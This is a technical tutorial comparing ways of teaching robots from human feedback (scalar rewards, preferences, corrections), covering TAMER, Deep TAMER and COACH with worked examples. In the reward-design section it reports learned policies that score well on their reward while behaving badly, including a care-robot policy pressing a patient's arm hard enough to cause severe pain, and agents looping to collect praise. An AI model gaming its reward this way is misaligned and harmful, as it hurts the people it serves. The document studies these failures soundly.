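# Teaching robots from human feedback: scalar rewards, trajectory preferences and corrections compared

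## Three ways to tell a robot what you want

When a robot learns from human feedback, a person, here called the teacher, watches the robot and responds to what it does, and a learning algorithm changes the robot's behaviour to fit the response. The teacher does not program the robot and does not have to perform the whole task for it. The response can be a number or a button press (scalar feedback), a choice of the best of two or more movements (a preference), or a change the teacher makes to the movement itself, on a screen or by moving the robot's arm by hand (a correction).

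The field takes most of its vocabulary from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as possible. A *state* describes the situation at one moment: for a robot arm, the angles of its joints and the positions of the things around it. An *action* is what the robot does next, for instance a command to its motors. The *policy* is the rule by which the robot picks an action in each state, and a *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in one attempt or a segment of it. A *reward function* gives each state or action a number for how good it is. Adding those numbers along a trajectory gives its *return*:

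$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 1, the return is the plain sum of the rewards. A reinforcement learning algorithm searches for the policy with the highest expected return. The reward function is its only information about the goal, so the result depends heavily on whoever writes that function.

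### Writing the reward by hand

The reward that matches the task most closely is often useless for learning. A reward of 1 when the cup stands on the shelf and 0 otherwise expresses the task exactly, but a robot that starts out moving at random may never receive the 1. Engineers therefore add intermediate rewards, for getting nearer to the cup or for gripping it, and adjust them until the robot behaves as intended. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts and found that 92% had arrived at their latest reward function by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports that trial and error was also used in all eight driving publications whose authors described their process.

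Trial and error can end at the wrong reward even when the task is simple. Booth and colleagues gave 30 experts a toy problem in which an agent in a small grid should spend as many steps as possible not hungry. Food is in one corner and water in another, and the agent can eat only when it is not thirsty. Of the experts, 53% wrote a reward function whose optimal policy departs significantly from what they wanted. For example, if the reward for being hungry but not thirsty is at least as high as the reward for either state in which the agent is not hungry, the optimal policy is to walk to the water and keep drinking. The experts tended to judge how good each step was by itself, but the algorithm adds the rewards up, so a modest bonus collected at every step can outweigh what the designer cared about.

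*RDA* (2026) points out that real tasks also have several conflicting objectives, and one number has to cover them all. In its example, a hand-written reward gets a humanoid to reach a box but not to deliver it.

Large language models have taken over some of this work. They propose reward code and revise it after seeing how the trained robot did, and according to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) the results typically far surpass human-written rewards. But a high score is not the same as the behaviour somebody wanted. One policy in that comparison, for a simulated care robot that should scratch a patient's itch, scored well on the benchmark's own reward while at one point pressing on the patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. In the humanoid walking and crawling tasks, 9 of 67 learned policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward,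 and the raters judged all nine unnatural. (The raters were two of the paper's authors, so this is a small check, though flailing is not a subtle defect.)

Some evidence points the other way. Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, had people without AI expertise specify simple tasks either as a goal to reach or as a reward function. They found people about equally capable at both, which doesn't show that people get rewards right, and people strongly preferred goals. A flawed reward can still be worth keeping. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses human preferences to repair a hand-written reward, and in its benchmark tests this substantially outperformed learning a reward from preferences alone.

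### Showing the whole movement

A person could also demonstrate the task instead of giving the robot numbers. In kinesthetic teaching, a common method, the person guides the arm by hand from start to finish while the robot records its joint angles. This is difficult when the arm has many joints. In *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*, Jain, Sharma and colleagues (2016) worked with robots that have seven joints in each arm. A demonstration on such an arm has to specify both where the hand is and how the whole arm is bent at every moment, and the motion has to be consistent throughout. They compare the problem to web search, where users find it hard to name the best pages for a query but much easier to click on the better of the results on the screen.

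In *Trajectories and Keyframes for Kinesthetic Teaching*, Akgun, Cakmak and colleagues (2012) asked 34 students with no background in robotics or machine learning to teach a humanoid with seven-joint arms. In tasks with a clear goal, such as putting a block through a hole or closing the lid of a box, 46% taught a fully successful skill by recording the complete movement, compared with 27% by recording only a few separate poses. When recording poses, participants commonly forgot the ones that would have steered the arm around obstacles. The success rate was highest, at 64%, when 22 of the students edited the poses of a ready-made skill that narrowly failed, such as a touch that missed by a few centimetres. Everyone did this last, so practice may account for part of the gain.

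The 46% shows that novices can give full demonstrations of easy tasks. But two animation experts rated gestures such as a salute or a wave as further from perfect when they came from complete recordings. Akgun and colleagues attributed this partly to the difficulty of moving seven joints smoothly.

Another argument for feedback is that demonstrations contain only the situations the teacher gets into, as Celemin, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues (2022) note in *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics*. A robot that drifts off the demonstrated path ends up in situations for which it has no data. Feedback on the robot's own attempts covers those situations.

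### Scores, choices and corrections

Demonstrations and corrections can look alike, since a person may physically move the robot's arm in both. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) defines a demonstration as guiding the arm through the entire task, and a correction as pushing, pulling or twisting it to fix part of its motion.

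With scalar feedback, the teacher rates a single action or a finished attempt with a button, a number or a row of stars. This takes almost no effort, but the rating does not show what would have been better, and when it comes during the movement, it may not be clear which moment the teacher meant. Two stars from a strict teacher also mean something different from two stars from a generous one, and the same teacher may grow stricter over an afternoon.

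To give a preference, the teacher compares at least two trajectories and picks the best one. The teacher doesn't have to keep a rating scale consistent, but the choice doesn't show how much better the winner was or why, and all the trajectories may have been bad. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019) calls this kind of learning very inefficient, because the algorithm has to infer a continuous reward function from binary answers.

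In a correction, the teacher changes a movement that the robot proposes or is already carrying out. Unlike a score, the change shows which way to adjust the movement. But the teacher doesn't say which part of the change was deliberate, and someone who pushes a robot's arm down may also twist it by accident. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) observe that people's corrections are often noisy, and they try to reduce the unintended learning that results.

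What the robot learns also depends on how an algorithm translates a click, a number or a displaced arm into a reward signal, a necessary step that Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) emphasise in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*. Robots can respond to the same push in different ways. Conventional controllers treat it as a disturbance, and the arm returns to its old path once the person lets go. Most of the work on corrections surveyed in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) changes the robot's trajectory but not its reward function. Losey and colleagues instead treat the push as evidence about the person's objective, so later movements change too.

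Different interfaces can also feed the same algorithm. Jain and colleagues built three, in which the user clicks on a better path in a ranked list, drags a point of the path on a screen, or holds the robot's wrist and moves the arm. All three give the algorithm the same information, that the user's path is better than the one the robot proposed. An experiment that compares choosing a path with pushing the arm therefore usually varies both the interface and the algorithm, and it takes extra work to tell which made the difference. Giving feedback is convenient, but Rani and colleagues point out that people who do so have less control over how the system interprets it than people who write the objective themselves.

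### An arm that carries a cup

Suppose an arm has to carry a full cup across a table. For feedback to teach it anything, the algorithm needs a description of paths in which the teacher's wishes can show up. One common description is a list of *features*, measured properties of a trajectory. Two will do here: the height of the cup above the table and its tilt, each summed over the path in arbitrary units. A *linear reward* multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results, so that the return of a path ξ is

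$$R(\xi) = w_{\text{height}} \cdot \text{height}(\xi) + w_{\text{tilt}} \cdot \text{tilt}(\xi)$$

If the reward at each step is linear in the features, so is the return, which is the sum of those rewards over the path. The features of the whole path are therefore enough to compute it. Jain and colleagues use the same linear form with many more features, and one of their examples is a choice between a path that contorts the arm and one that tilts the cup.

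The teacher in this example wants the cup low and upright, and one unit of tilt bothers them twice as much as one unit of height. Their true weights are (−1, −2). Three paths are available:

| Path | Height | Tilt | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.8 − 0.2 = −1.0 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.3 − 0.2 = −0.5 |
| C | 0.35 | 0.5 | −0.35 − 1.0 = −1.35 |

B is the best. The robot can measure the features but does not know the weights. Its *reward model* is its estimate of those weights.

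To give a score, the teacher might watch the arm carry the cup along A and rate it two stars out of five. To give a choice, the teacher could watch both A and B and pick B. To give a push, the teacher could press the arm down towards the table while it moves along A, until it follows B instead.

A and B have the same tilt, so this choice and this push give information only about height. The two-star rating reflects both features but doesn't show which one accounts for the three missing stars. If the teacher also cares about the distance to a laptop on the table, the reward model can't learn this from any amount of feedback, because none of its features measures that distance.

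### A model of a fallible teacher

Teachers make mistakes. If the algorithm treated every choice as certain, a single slip could rule out the true weights for good. Many systems therefore assume that people choose better options more often, but not always. The usual form of this *noisy choice model* makes the probability of an option proportional to the exponential of its return:

$$P(\text{teacher picks } i) = \frac{\exp(\beta R_i)}{\sum_j \exp(\beta R_j)}$$

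The sum runs over all the options. With two options, this is the pairwise model used in most preference learning. The parameter β represents how reliable the teacher is. At β = 0, the teacher chooses at random. At β = 1, a teacher choosing among the three cup paths would take B 49% of the time, A 30% and C 21%. At β = 5, the shares are 91%, 7% and 1%. As β grows without limit, the teacher always picks the best option, and each choice becomes a hard constraint on the weights.

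The algorithm learns by using the formula to infer the weights from the teacher's choices. Suppose it starts with two equally likely hypotheses: the true weights (−1, −2), and the weights (−1, 0) of a teacher who does not care about tilt. With β = 5, the probability that the teacher picks B is 91% under the true weights but only 54% under the other hypothesis, where C is nearly as good. When the teacher picks B, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the true weights from 50% to 63%, and a second independent pick of B raises it to 74%. β and the weights enter the formula only as a product, so doubling all the weights and halving β changes no prediction. Choices alone therefore cannot show whether a teacher has weak preferences or chooses carelessly.

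*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) justifies the exponential with an argument that goes back to Luce in 1959. Suppose the ratio between the probabilities of two options depends only on the difference between their values, and not on what else is on offer. The ratio of A to B times the ratio of B to C must equal the ratio of A to C. Adding value differences must therefore multiply the probability ratios, and the only increasing functions that do this are exponentials. Jeon and colleagues, who argue that even a push or an off switch can count as a choice, derive the formula differently. They assume that a person's choices are on average within a certain margin of the best, and otherwise assume as little as possible about the person. A wider margin means a lower β.

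Luce's assumption fails when options resemble each other, as Pitis acknowledges. Suppose the cup example had a fourth path, a near-copy of B that runs a centimetre to the left and has the same features. At β = 1, the two versions of B would have a combined probability of 66%, up from 49% for B alone, and the probability of A would drop from 30% to 20%. A real teacher would presumably see the two as the same path and be no less likely to pick A than before. This hardly matters when the teacher compares two clips on a screen, but it could matter a good deal for a push, where the alternatives are all the other pushes the teacher might have given, most of them almost identical.

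## Scoring actions as they happen: TAMER

The noisy choice model describes a teacher who picks among options, but a teacher who presses a button while the robot moves is not obviously doing that. A more direct way to use the presses is to learn to predict them, then take the action predicted to earn the most approval. Knox and Stone (2009) built TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) on this idea in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*. The teacher watches an agent, which may be a robot or a game-playing program, and has one key for approval and one for disapproval. The agent receives no other information about the goal.

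### Predicting the next button press

TAMER assumes that the teacher has a function $H$ in mind, which gives a number to every action in every state. The agent fits a reward model $\hat H$ to the feedback and picks the action with the highest prediction:

$$a = \arg\max_{a'} \hat H(s, a')$$

Suppose for now that a press $h$, worth +1 or −1, can only refer to the latest action. Learning $\hat H$ is then ordinary supervised learning, like predicting the price of a house from its size. The loss is the squared error of the prediction,

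$$\ell = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big[h - \hat H(s,a)\big]^2$$

and after every press the algorithm changes the parameters of $\hat H$ slightly to reduce it. The 2009 version used a linear model, so each update adds the features of the state and action to the weights, multiplied by the error and a small step size. If the teacher presses nothing, the weights stay as they are, because the teacher may have looked away, or may be satisfied and have stopped teaching.

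The agent only needs $\hat H$ to rank the actions in each state correctly, not to reproduce the teacher's numbers. This helps if teachers grow stricter as the agent improves, which Knox and Stone suspected but did not test. COACH, the subject of the next section, starts from the premise that feedback depends on the agent's current behaviour.

The agent doesn't explore on purpose either. If it picks a bad action, the teacher presses the disapproval key, the prediction for that action falls, and eventually another action ranks higher and the agent tries it. This fails if the teacher doesn't know about the best action.

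Unlike an ordinary reinforcement learning agent, the TAMER agent also never looks ahead. Its discount factor is zero, so the return is just the first reward, $r_0$. Knox and Stone justify this by assuming that the teacher already takes an action's later effects into account. When a hand-written reward comes only at the end of the task, the algorithm has to work out which earlier actions deserve the credit. A person watching can do this before pressing the key. For example, a teacher who disapproves of a Tetris move because it leaves a hole is already accounting for the trouble the hole will cause ten moves later. On this assumption, the agent doesn't need to add up future feedback.

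### Feedback that comes late

In Tetris, the agent makes less than one move per second, so the teacher can judge each move before the next one. In Mountain Car, a standard test problem, a car has to rock back and forth between two hills until it has enough momentum to reach the top. The agent acts about every 150 milliseconds, so it has already taken another action by the time the teacher reacts.

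TAMER handles this with a probability density $f$ over the teacher's delay. A time step that began $t_i$ seconds before the press and ended $t_{i-1}$ seconds before it gets the credit

$$c_i = \int_{t_{i-1}}^{t_i} f(x)\,dx$$

which is the probability that the teacher meant that step. The credits add up to 1. Knox and Stone set $f$ to zero for delays under 0.2 seconds, since nobody reacts faster, and for Mountain Car they spread it evenly between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds. If a step has just ended when the teacher presses the key, that step gets no credit, the one before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each. The loss then compares the press with the credit-weighted average of the predictions:

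$$\ell = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[h - \sum_i c_i\, \hat H(s_i, a_i)\Big]^2$$

So one press changes the predictions for several actions, including some the teacher didn't mean to judge. Knox and Stone expected this to do little harm. A useless action that comes just before a good one will get some undeserved approval, but over many presses it should also come before bad ones.

### Tetris and Mountain Car

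The TAMER experiments described here date from 2009 to 2020, so they don't measure what a current robot could learn from the same two buttons.

Nine people taught the Tetris agent. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Supplemental site for Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, told those without a computer science background to expect about 10 minutes of practice and 15 minutes of real training. By the third game, the agents cleared an average of 66 lines per game. Knox and Stone compared this with published results for agents that learned without a teacher. One of those agents needed 120 games to reach 50 lines. The strongest reached hundreds of thousands of lines per game, but learned nothing in their first 500 games. TAMER learned much faster than the strongest agents, but its scores peaked far lower. Most teachers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they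 did not think they could improve the agent further.

The 19 Mountain Car teachers each trained three agents for 20 attempts per agent, with the first agent as practice. The baselines were two versions of Sarsa(λ), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that works well on this problem. One was tuned to do well after 3 attempts and the other after 20. TAMER agents beat the 3-attempt version throughout. They beat the 20-attempt version for the first five attempts and were about level with it afterwards, though the five worst teachers' agents did somewhat worse than it. The four teachers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other 15.

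### Five behaviours for a robot on wheels

Knox, Stone and Breazeal moved TAMER to a physical robot in *Training a Robot via Human Feedback* (2013). Two earlier projects had used such feedback on robots, but one also relied on demonstrations, a hand-written reward and simulation, and the teacher in the other followed a fixed rule about when to give feedback. Knox and colleagues describe theirs as the first robot taught purely by feedback a person gave freely.

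The robot, Nexi, drove on wheels and could turn left, turn right, go forward or stay still at each step. It chose based only on its distance and angle to an object that the teacher could move around the room. The teacher held a presentation remote with one button for +1, one for −1, and another that switched learning off and stopped the robot to prevent collisions. To predict the feedback for an action, the algorithm averaged the feedback it had received for that action in the most similar earlier situations. When those situations were not very similar, it moved the prediction towards zero so that a few early punishments would not make Nexi stop choosing an action altogether.

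Only one person taught the robot, Knox himself. He trained five behaviours without changing the algorithm between them:

| Behaviour | What Nexi should do | Active training (minutes) | Whole session (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to | Drive to the object and stop right in front of it | 27.3 | 38.5 |
| Keep conversational distance | Drive to the object and stop about two feet away | 9.5 | 11.4 |
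| Look away | Turn until it faces away from the object | 5.9 | 7.9 |
| Toy tantrum | Stay still while the object is near its front, otherwise turn from side to side | 4.7 | 6.9 |
| Magnetic control | Move as if the object repelled it from behind | 7.3 | 16.4 |

The first behaviour took much longer to teach than the other four, but the comparison isn't fair because Knox had half a day more practice, a better teaching strategy and a working alarm when he taught the others.

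Sessions failed most often because the object moved out of range of the motion capture cameras on the ceiling or walls. Nexi then kept acting on the object's last known position while Knox judged the robot by where the object really was, so the algorithm recorded his feedback against the wrong position. After he and his colleagues added an alarm that sounded whenever the cameras lost the object, he taught the remaining four behaviours in four consecutive sessions. Nexi's motors also took a moment to change speed, so an action began in the software before anyone could see it, and a press could be credited to the wrong action. Knox and colleagues made each action last 1.5 seconds, or 2.5 seconds for a turn, so that the teacher had visible movement to judge.

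These problems rarely arise in simulation, and they would affect any robot that learns from live feedback. The study shows that the method can work on hardware when an expert teaches a robot with two inputs and four actions. It doesn't show how well a novice would do, or whether two buttons are enough for an arm with seven joints.

### Deep TAMER

A linear model or an average over similar situations works when someone has already described the world with a few useful numbers. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced the model with a deep neural network so that an agent could learn from a camera image or a screen. The paper tested this on the Atari game Bowling, in which the player positions a character, releases the ball and can make it spin once on its way to the pins.

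They also changed the loss. For each press and each recent step, Deep TAMER uses

$$\ell = w\,\big[\hat H(s,a) - h\big]^2$$

where the weight $w$ is the credit from the delay density. In the Mountain Car example, a press of +1 produces no error in the original TAMER as long as the weighted average of the predictions is 1. Predictions of 0, 0 and 2.67 for the three steps that share the credit would do if one of the two 37.5% steps has the 2.67. Deep TAMER's loss reaches zero only if the model predicts 1 for every one of them. Warnell and colleagues hypothesised that this is closer to what teachers mean, as they judge individual actions. It is also cruder in one respect: with about 20 steps per second and a delay window from 0.2 to 4 seconds, some 76 steps all get the same label.

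A network with many parameters normally needs far more data than a person can supply. Warnell and colleagues therefore trained the first part of the network before any teaching, using images from random play. It learned to compress two game screens of 160 by 160 pixels into 100 numbers from which a second network could reconstruct them. Only the small remaining part learned from the teacher. The algorithm also stored all the feedback and reused it, updating the model every 10 steps although teachers gave feedback only about once every 25.

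Nine people practised for 10 minutes and then trained a fresh agent for 15 minutes, typically giving on the order of 1,000 signals. On average, the agents outscored their teachers after 7 minutes and a professional game tester after 15. All nine agents at least matched their own teacher, and six did better. Another nine people used the original TAMER with a linear model on the same images, and their agents learned nothing useful. Two deep reinforcement learning algorithms also failed in the same 15 minutes. More training would not have helped, since published agents of this kind scored between 35 and 70 out of 270 even after days of training.

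So people can teach an agent to do something better than they can do it themselves, at least when the hard part is execution. But Warnell and colleagues tried only Bowling, which suits this kind of teaching unusually well because a few actions decide each throw and the result appears on the screen seconds later.

The teachers tended to wait until the pins had fallen before they pressed a key, 2 to 4 seconds after the actions that mattered, so the choice of delay density was important. Agents did worse when eight people trained them with a density from the original TAMER work, which puts only about 1% of the credit on delays of more than two seconds. The teachers' waiting also partly conflicts with the argument for a discount factor of zero, which relies on teachers foreseeing the outcome of an action and judging it on the spot. The method still worked because the outcome arrived inside the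 4-second window. If a bad grip makes a robot drop a cup half a minute later, a teacher who waits for the crash will punish whatever the arm was doing just before it.

### Why praise can keep a robot from finishing

Knox and Stone showed in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012) that raising the discount factor to let the agent plan ahead, as reinforcement learning agents normally do, can go badly wrong because people give more praise than blame. In data from 46 people who had taught TAMER agents, 45 gave more positive than negative feedback in total, and the other gave equal amounts. Among them were eight Tetris teachers whose agents could not clear even ten lines per game, and these teachers also gave mostly praise.

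Suppose the arm with the cup can move in a circle above the table, and the reward model predicts +0.1 for every step of the circle because the cup stays upright. Putting the cup on the shelf earns +1 and ends the attempt. With a discount factor of 0.99, circling for ever is worth

$$0.1 + 0.99 \cdot 0.1 + 0.99^2 \cdot 0.1 + \dots = \frac{0.1}{1 - 0.99} = 10$$

against 1 for finishing. An agent that maximises the return will circle. The two options are worth the same at a discount factor of 0.9, and below that finishing wins. With no discounting at all, the circle is worth infinitely much, and no reward for finishing is large enough. Knox and Stone call this the *positive circuits* problem. The teacher doesn't have to approve of the circling. It is enough that somewhere there is a loop on which the predicted praise outweighs the predicted blame.

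Knox and Stone first tested the idea with the reward models of the 19 Mountain Car teachers. For each model, a reinforcement learning algorithm searched for the best behaviour at 15 discount factors from 0 to 1. With a discount factor of 1, all 19 agents ended with the worst possible performance, and with 0.99, 18 of them did. Yet all 19 collected more predicted praise at 1 than at 0. Knox and Stone watched five of the agents with a discount factor of 1, and each was moving in a loop.

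However, those teachers had trained shortsighted agents and might have given different feedback to a far-sighted one. So in a second experiment, 42 people recruited online each taught an agent that already used the discount factor being tested. They had to lead a simulated robot through a 30-cell maze whose shortest route took 19 moves. A session ended when the robot had reached the goal five times or made 300 moves, which took about four minutes. Fewer teachers succeeded at higher discount factors. The difference between 0 and 1 was significant (p = 0.0006), but the difference between 0 and 0.7 was not. Of the 42 reward models, 35 contained a loop with more praise than blame, including half of those from teachers who had mostly punished.

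Some teachers noticed that praise wasn't helping. One, whose agent had a discount factor of 0.9, reported that the robot hardly responded to the reward key and that only punishment worked. A teacher who knows this from the start can do well. Li, Gomez and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Interactive Reinforcement Agent Planning with Human Demonstration*, describe TAMER agents that one of them trained in a 30-cell maze at discount factors from 0 to 0.99, until each agent found the best route. Depending on the discount factor, 75% to 82% of the feedback was negative. Mostly negative feedback can work for a researcher, but two thirds of the teachers in Knox and Stone's maze experiment gave more praise than punishment.

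Other researchers had already tended to use low discount factors, mostly between 0.7 and 0.9, apparently without commenting on it. One project used 0.99, but its time steps lasted only 5 milliseconds, so feedback one second ahead counted for about 13% of its value.

### What shortsightedness costs

An agent with a discount factor of zero learns what to do in each situation but not the goal of the task, so the teacher has to approve or disapprove of every step. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) describes this as micromanaging. If somebody puts a box in the cup's usual path, a far-sighted agent that has learned the value of reaching the shelf, and knows how its actions change the world, can plan a way around the box. A TAMER agent needs new feedback for the detour. It also can't discover a better route that the teacher hasn't thought of.

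Knox and Stone found a way to restore some foresight. In the usual set-up, the attempt ends when the agent reaches the goal, so it can earn no further reward. They instead made the task look continuous to the agent, so that reaching the goal takes it back to the start, where it can earn more praise. In the cup example, suppose the way to the shelf takes 19 steps, with +0.1 for each of the first 18 and +1 for the last. At a discount factor of 0.99, going to the shelf once and stopping is worth about 2.5. Going there repeatedly is worth about 14.3, which is more than the 10 for circling.

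With this change, people successfully taught agents the maze at every discount factor below 1, and the choice of discount factor no longer affected performance much. Knox and Stone call the result at 0.99 the first successful far-sighted learning from human reward. Further tests with the same data gave some evidence that the far-sighted agents had learned where the goal was, not only which moves led there.

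Their algorithm, VI-TAMER, runs TAMER's feedback model alongside a planner that recalculates the value of all 30 cells every 20 milliseconds. A seven-joint arm and the objects around it have too many possible positions for this, so a practical planner concentrates on states near the current one. When Knox and Stone limited their agents in this way, the surplus of praise caused problems again, even in the continuous task.

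The shortsighted version is still easier to use, but it needs many button presses, and people tire of giving them. Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020), in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, note that in several TAMER studies teachers gave plenty of feedback early on and very little later. To find a signal that takes less effort, they had 561 visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam, aged 6 to 72, teach an agent to play a version of Super Mario while a camera recorded their faces. Only the key presses trained the agents during the visit, because reading expressions reliably in real time was too hard. Afterwards, Li and colleagues trained a network to predict the presses from the recordings, and in simulation an agent could learn from those predictions alone. The predictions were more accurate for people who had been told that their expressions would count, because these people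 tended to exaggerate them.

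## Scoring relative to what the robot already does: COACH

TAMER treats the teacher's approval of an action as a fixed quantity that the agent has to estimate. Dog trainers, by contrast, reward a puppy's first clumsy attempt to sit, then stop rewarding the same attempt once the dog can do better. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested whether people also judge a software agent's actions relative to its earlier behaviour. They then built an algorithm around the result, called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans).

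### The same step from three different dogs

The researchers recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to train a virtual dog. The dog had to cross a grid to a yellow cell as fast as possible without stepping on green cells. Participants first read that their dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, and saw examples of each. A bad dog walked straight through the green cells, an alright dog took a needlessly long way around them, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. After every step, the participant set a slider between punishment (scolding or a mild electric shock) and reward (praise or treats), recorded as a number from −50 to 50.

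The dog didn't really learn. It followed a script for three walks, behaving as its label promised on the first two and "alright" on the third. On the first step of the third walk, all participants therefore judged the same action in the same place, and only the dog's past differed:

| First two walks | Third walk | Mean score | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Alright | 9.8 | 24 | 22.2 |
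| Alright | Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Good | Alright | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

The dog that had improved got significantly higher scores than either of the others (p < 0.01 for both), which did not differ significantly from each other. If feedback depended only on the action, all three rows would be about the same. Earlier studies had found that teachers give less feedback as training goes on, but tiredness would explain that equally well. Tiredness wouldn't explain why people praise a step from one dog and punish the same step from another. However, the experimenters drew attention to the dog's past by telling participants how good it was, so the effect could be weaker when teachers have to find that out for themselves.

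### How praise can weaken a good habit

Feedback that depends on the current policy is standard practice in behaviour analysis, the field that studies how reward and punishment change behaviour. MacGlashan and colleagues take three strategies from it. With *diminishing returns*, the teacher praises a good action less and less as the learner adopts it, which saves effort and avoids the need to announce when training is over. With *differential feedback*, the teacher gives more praise for bigger improvements and more blame for bigger deteriorations. With *policy shaping*, the teacher praises an imperfect action while it is better than what the learner usually does, and punishes it once the learner usually does better.

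A learner that takes scores as fixed values can misread this feedback badly. Suppose a TAMER agent has learned from a burst of presses, which the interface adds together, that staying still is worth 5, and that moving forward is worth 3. The teacher sees it stay still and presses +1 once. Because 1 is below the predicted 5, the algorithm lowers its estimate. With no feedback the estimate would have stayed at 5, but an update that covers 60% of the gap lowers it to 2.6, and the agent starts to move.

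MacGlashan and colleagues produced this failure on a TurtleBot, a small robot on wheels. They wanted it to stay still whenever it saw a pink ball and to drive forward if it saw only a cylinder. TAMER learned the first rule from many rapid rewards and the second from further feedback. When the robot was shown both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after the teacher rewarded it once for this, it drove forward.

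### The advantage as a model of praise

COACH assumes that a score expresses the *advantage* of an action, meaning how much better it is than what the robot would currently do on average in the same state. Let $Q^\pi(s,a)$ be the expected return if the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its current policy π. Averaging this over the actions the policy might choose gives $V^\pi(s)$, the value of the state, and the advantage is the difference:

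$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

In the cup example, choosing a path can count as one action, so each path's $Q$ is its return: −1.0 for A, −0.5 for B and −1.35 for C. While the robot always takes A, the value of the state is −1.0 and B has an advantage of +0.5. If the robot takes A and B equally often, the value is −0.75 and B's advantage falls to +0.25. Once it always takes B, B's advantage is 0, although the path is as good as before. This decline in B's advantage is the pattern of diminishing returns. Policy shaping follows from the same formula: A has an advantage of +0.35 when the robot always spills along C, but −0.5 when it always takes B. Because the advantage is a difference in value, it is also larger for larger improvements.

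The dog study only partly fits this model. A dog that makes its usual detour for the third time is doing no better or worse than before, so its step has an advantage of zero. Participants punished it anyway, and gave it the lowest mean score of the three. They may have lost patience with a dog that ignored two rounds of feedback. The experiment is good evidence that scores depend on the learner's past behaviour, but weaker evidence that they equal the advantage.

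### Putting the teacher in the critic's place

COACH adapts a family of reinforcement learning algorithms called actor-critic methods. The actor is the policy, with adjustable parameters θ. The critic is a learned estimate of how valuable each state is, and after every step it computes how much better or worse things went than expected. On average that number equals the advantage. MacGlashan and colleagues remove the critic and use the teacher's feedback $f$ instead:

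$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\, \frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(s,a)}{\pi_\theta(s,a)}$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(s,a)$ is the direction in which to change the parameters to make the action more likely, and α is the step size. Dividing by the action's probability compensates for the fact that the robot gets more feedback on actions it takes more often. Positive feedback makes the action more likely and negative feedback makes it less likely.

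Suppose the arm is equally likely to choose path A or B, and each path has one parameter, with probabilities computed from exponentials of the parameters as in the noisy choice model. With α = 1, a score of +1 for B raises its probability from 50% to 73%. A score of +0.5 the next time still raises it, to 78%. A TAMER agent that had learned to predict +1 for B would have lowered its estimate after the second score.

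The teacher's reaction time is a problem here too, so COACH assigns each press to the action taken a fixed number of steps earlier. On the TurtleBot, this delay was six steps, or about 0.2 seconds. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which combined COACH with deep learning, reports that a different delay, one step of just over a second, worked for its task and teachers.

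A press may also refer to a whole series of actions. COACH therefore keeps an *eligibility trace* $e$, a running record of the directions that would make recent actions more likely. At every step, the algorithm shrinks the old trace by a factor λ between 0 and 1 and adds the latest direction. It then uses the trace for the update:

$$e \leftarrow \lambda e + \frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(s,a)}{\pi_\theta(s,a)}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha f e$$

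With a small λ, only the last few actions get credit. The TurtleBot made a decision every 33 milliseconds and had two traces, so the teacher could judge either a moment or nearly everything the robot had done. Ordinary presses of +1 and −1 used λ = 0.95, which halves an action's credit in just under half a second. A special press of +4 used λ = 0.9999, so an action from two minutes ago still got about 70% of the credit of the latest one.

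### What the convergence result assumes

COACH is called "convergent" because of a standard theorem about policy gradients. If the teacher's average feedback for an action equals $Q^\pi(s,a)$ minus any amount that is the same for all actions in that state, the basic update moves towards policies with higher expected return and converges to a local optimum. The amount subtracted doesn't change the average update. Action probabilities always add up to 1, so changing the feedback for every action by the same amount has effects on the policy that cancel out on average. The advantage is the case where the amount subtracted is $V^\pi(s)$.

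MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that a teacher would have to read the robot's policy directly to give exact feedback of this kind. In practice, the teacher has to guess the policy from the robot's behaviour. A local optimum can also be a poor policy, even though no small change improves it.

In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) examined other kinds of feedback. The teacher might score each action by its immediate reward, or give 1 for the correct action and 0 for any other. They found that the original COACH can then settle on a bad policy because it ignores the discount factor. In their example, an agent can go left for a reward of 4 followed by 10, or right for an immediate 10. Left is better only if the discount factor is above 0.6, but COACH always goes left because it behaves as if the factor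 were 1. The paper is inconsistent about advantage feedback. Its abstract lists this among the cases where COACH can do badly, but according to its analysis, COACH should converge.

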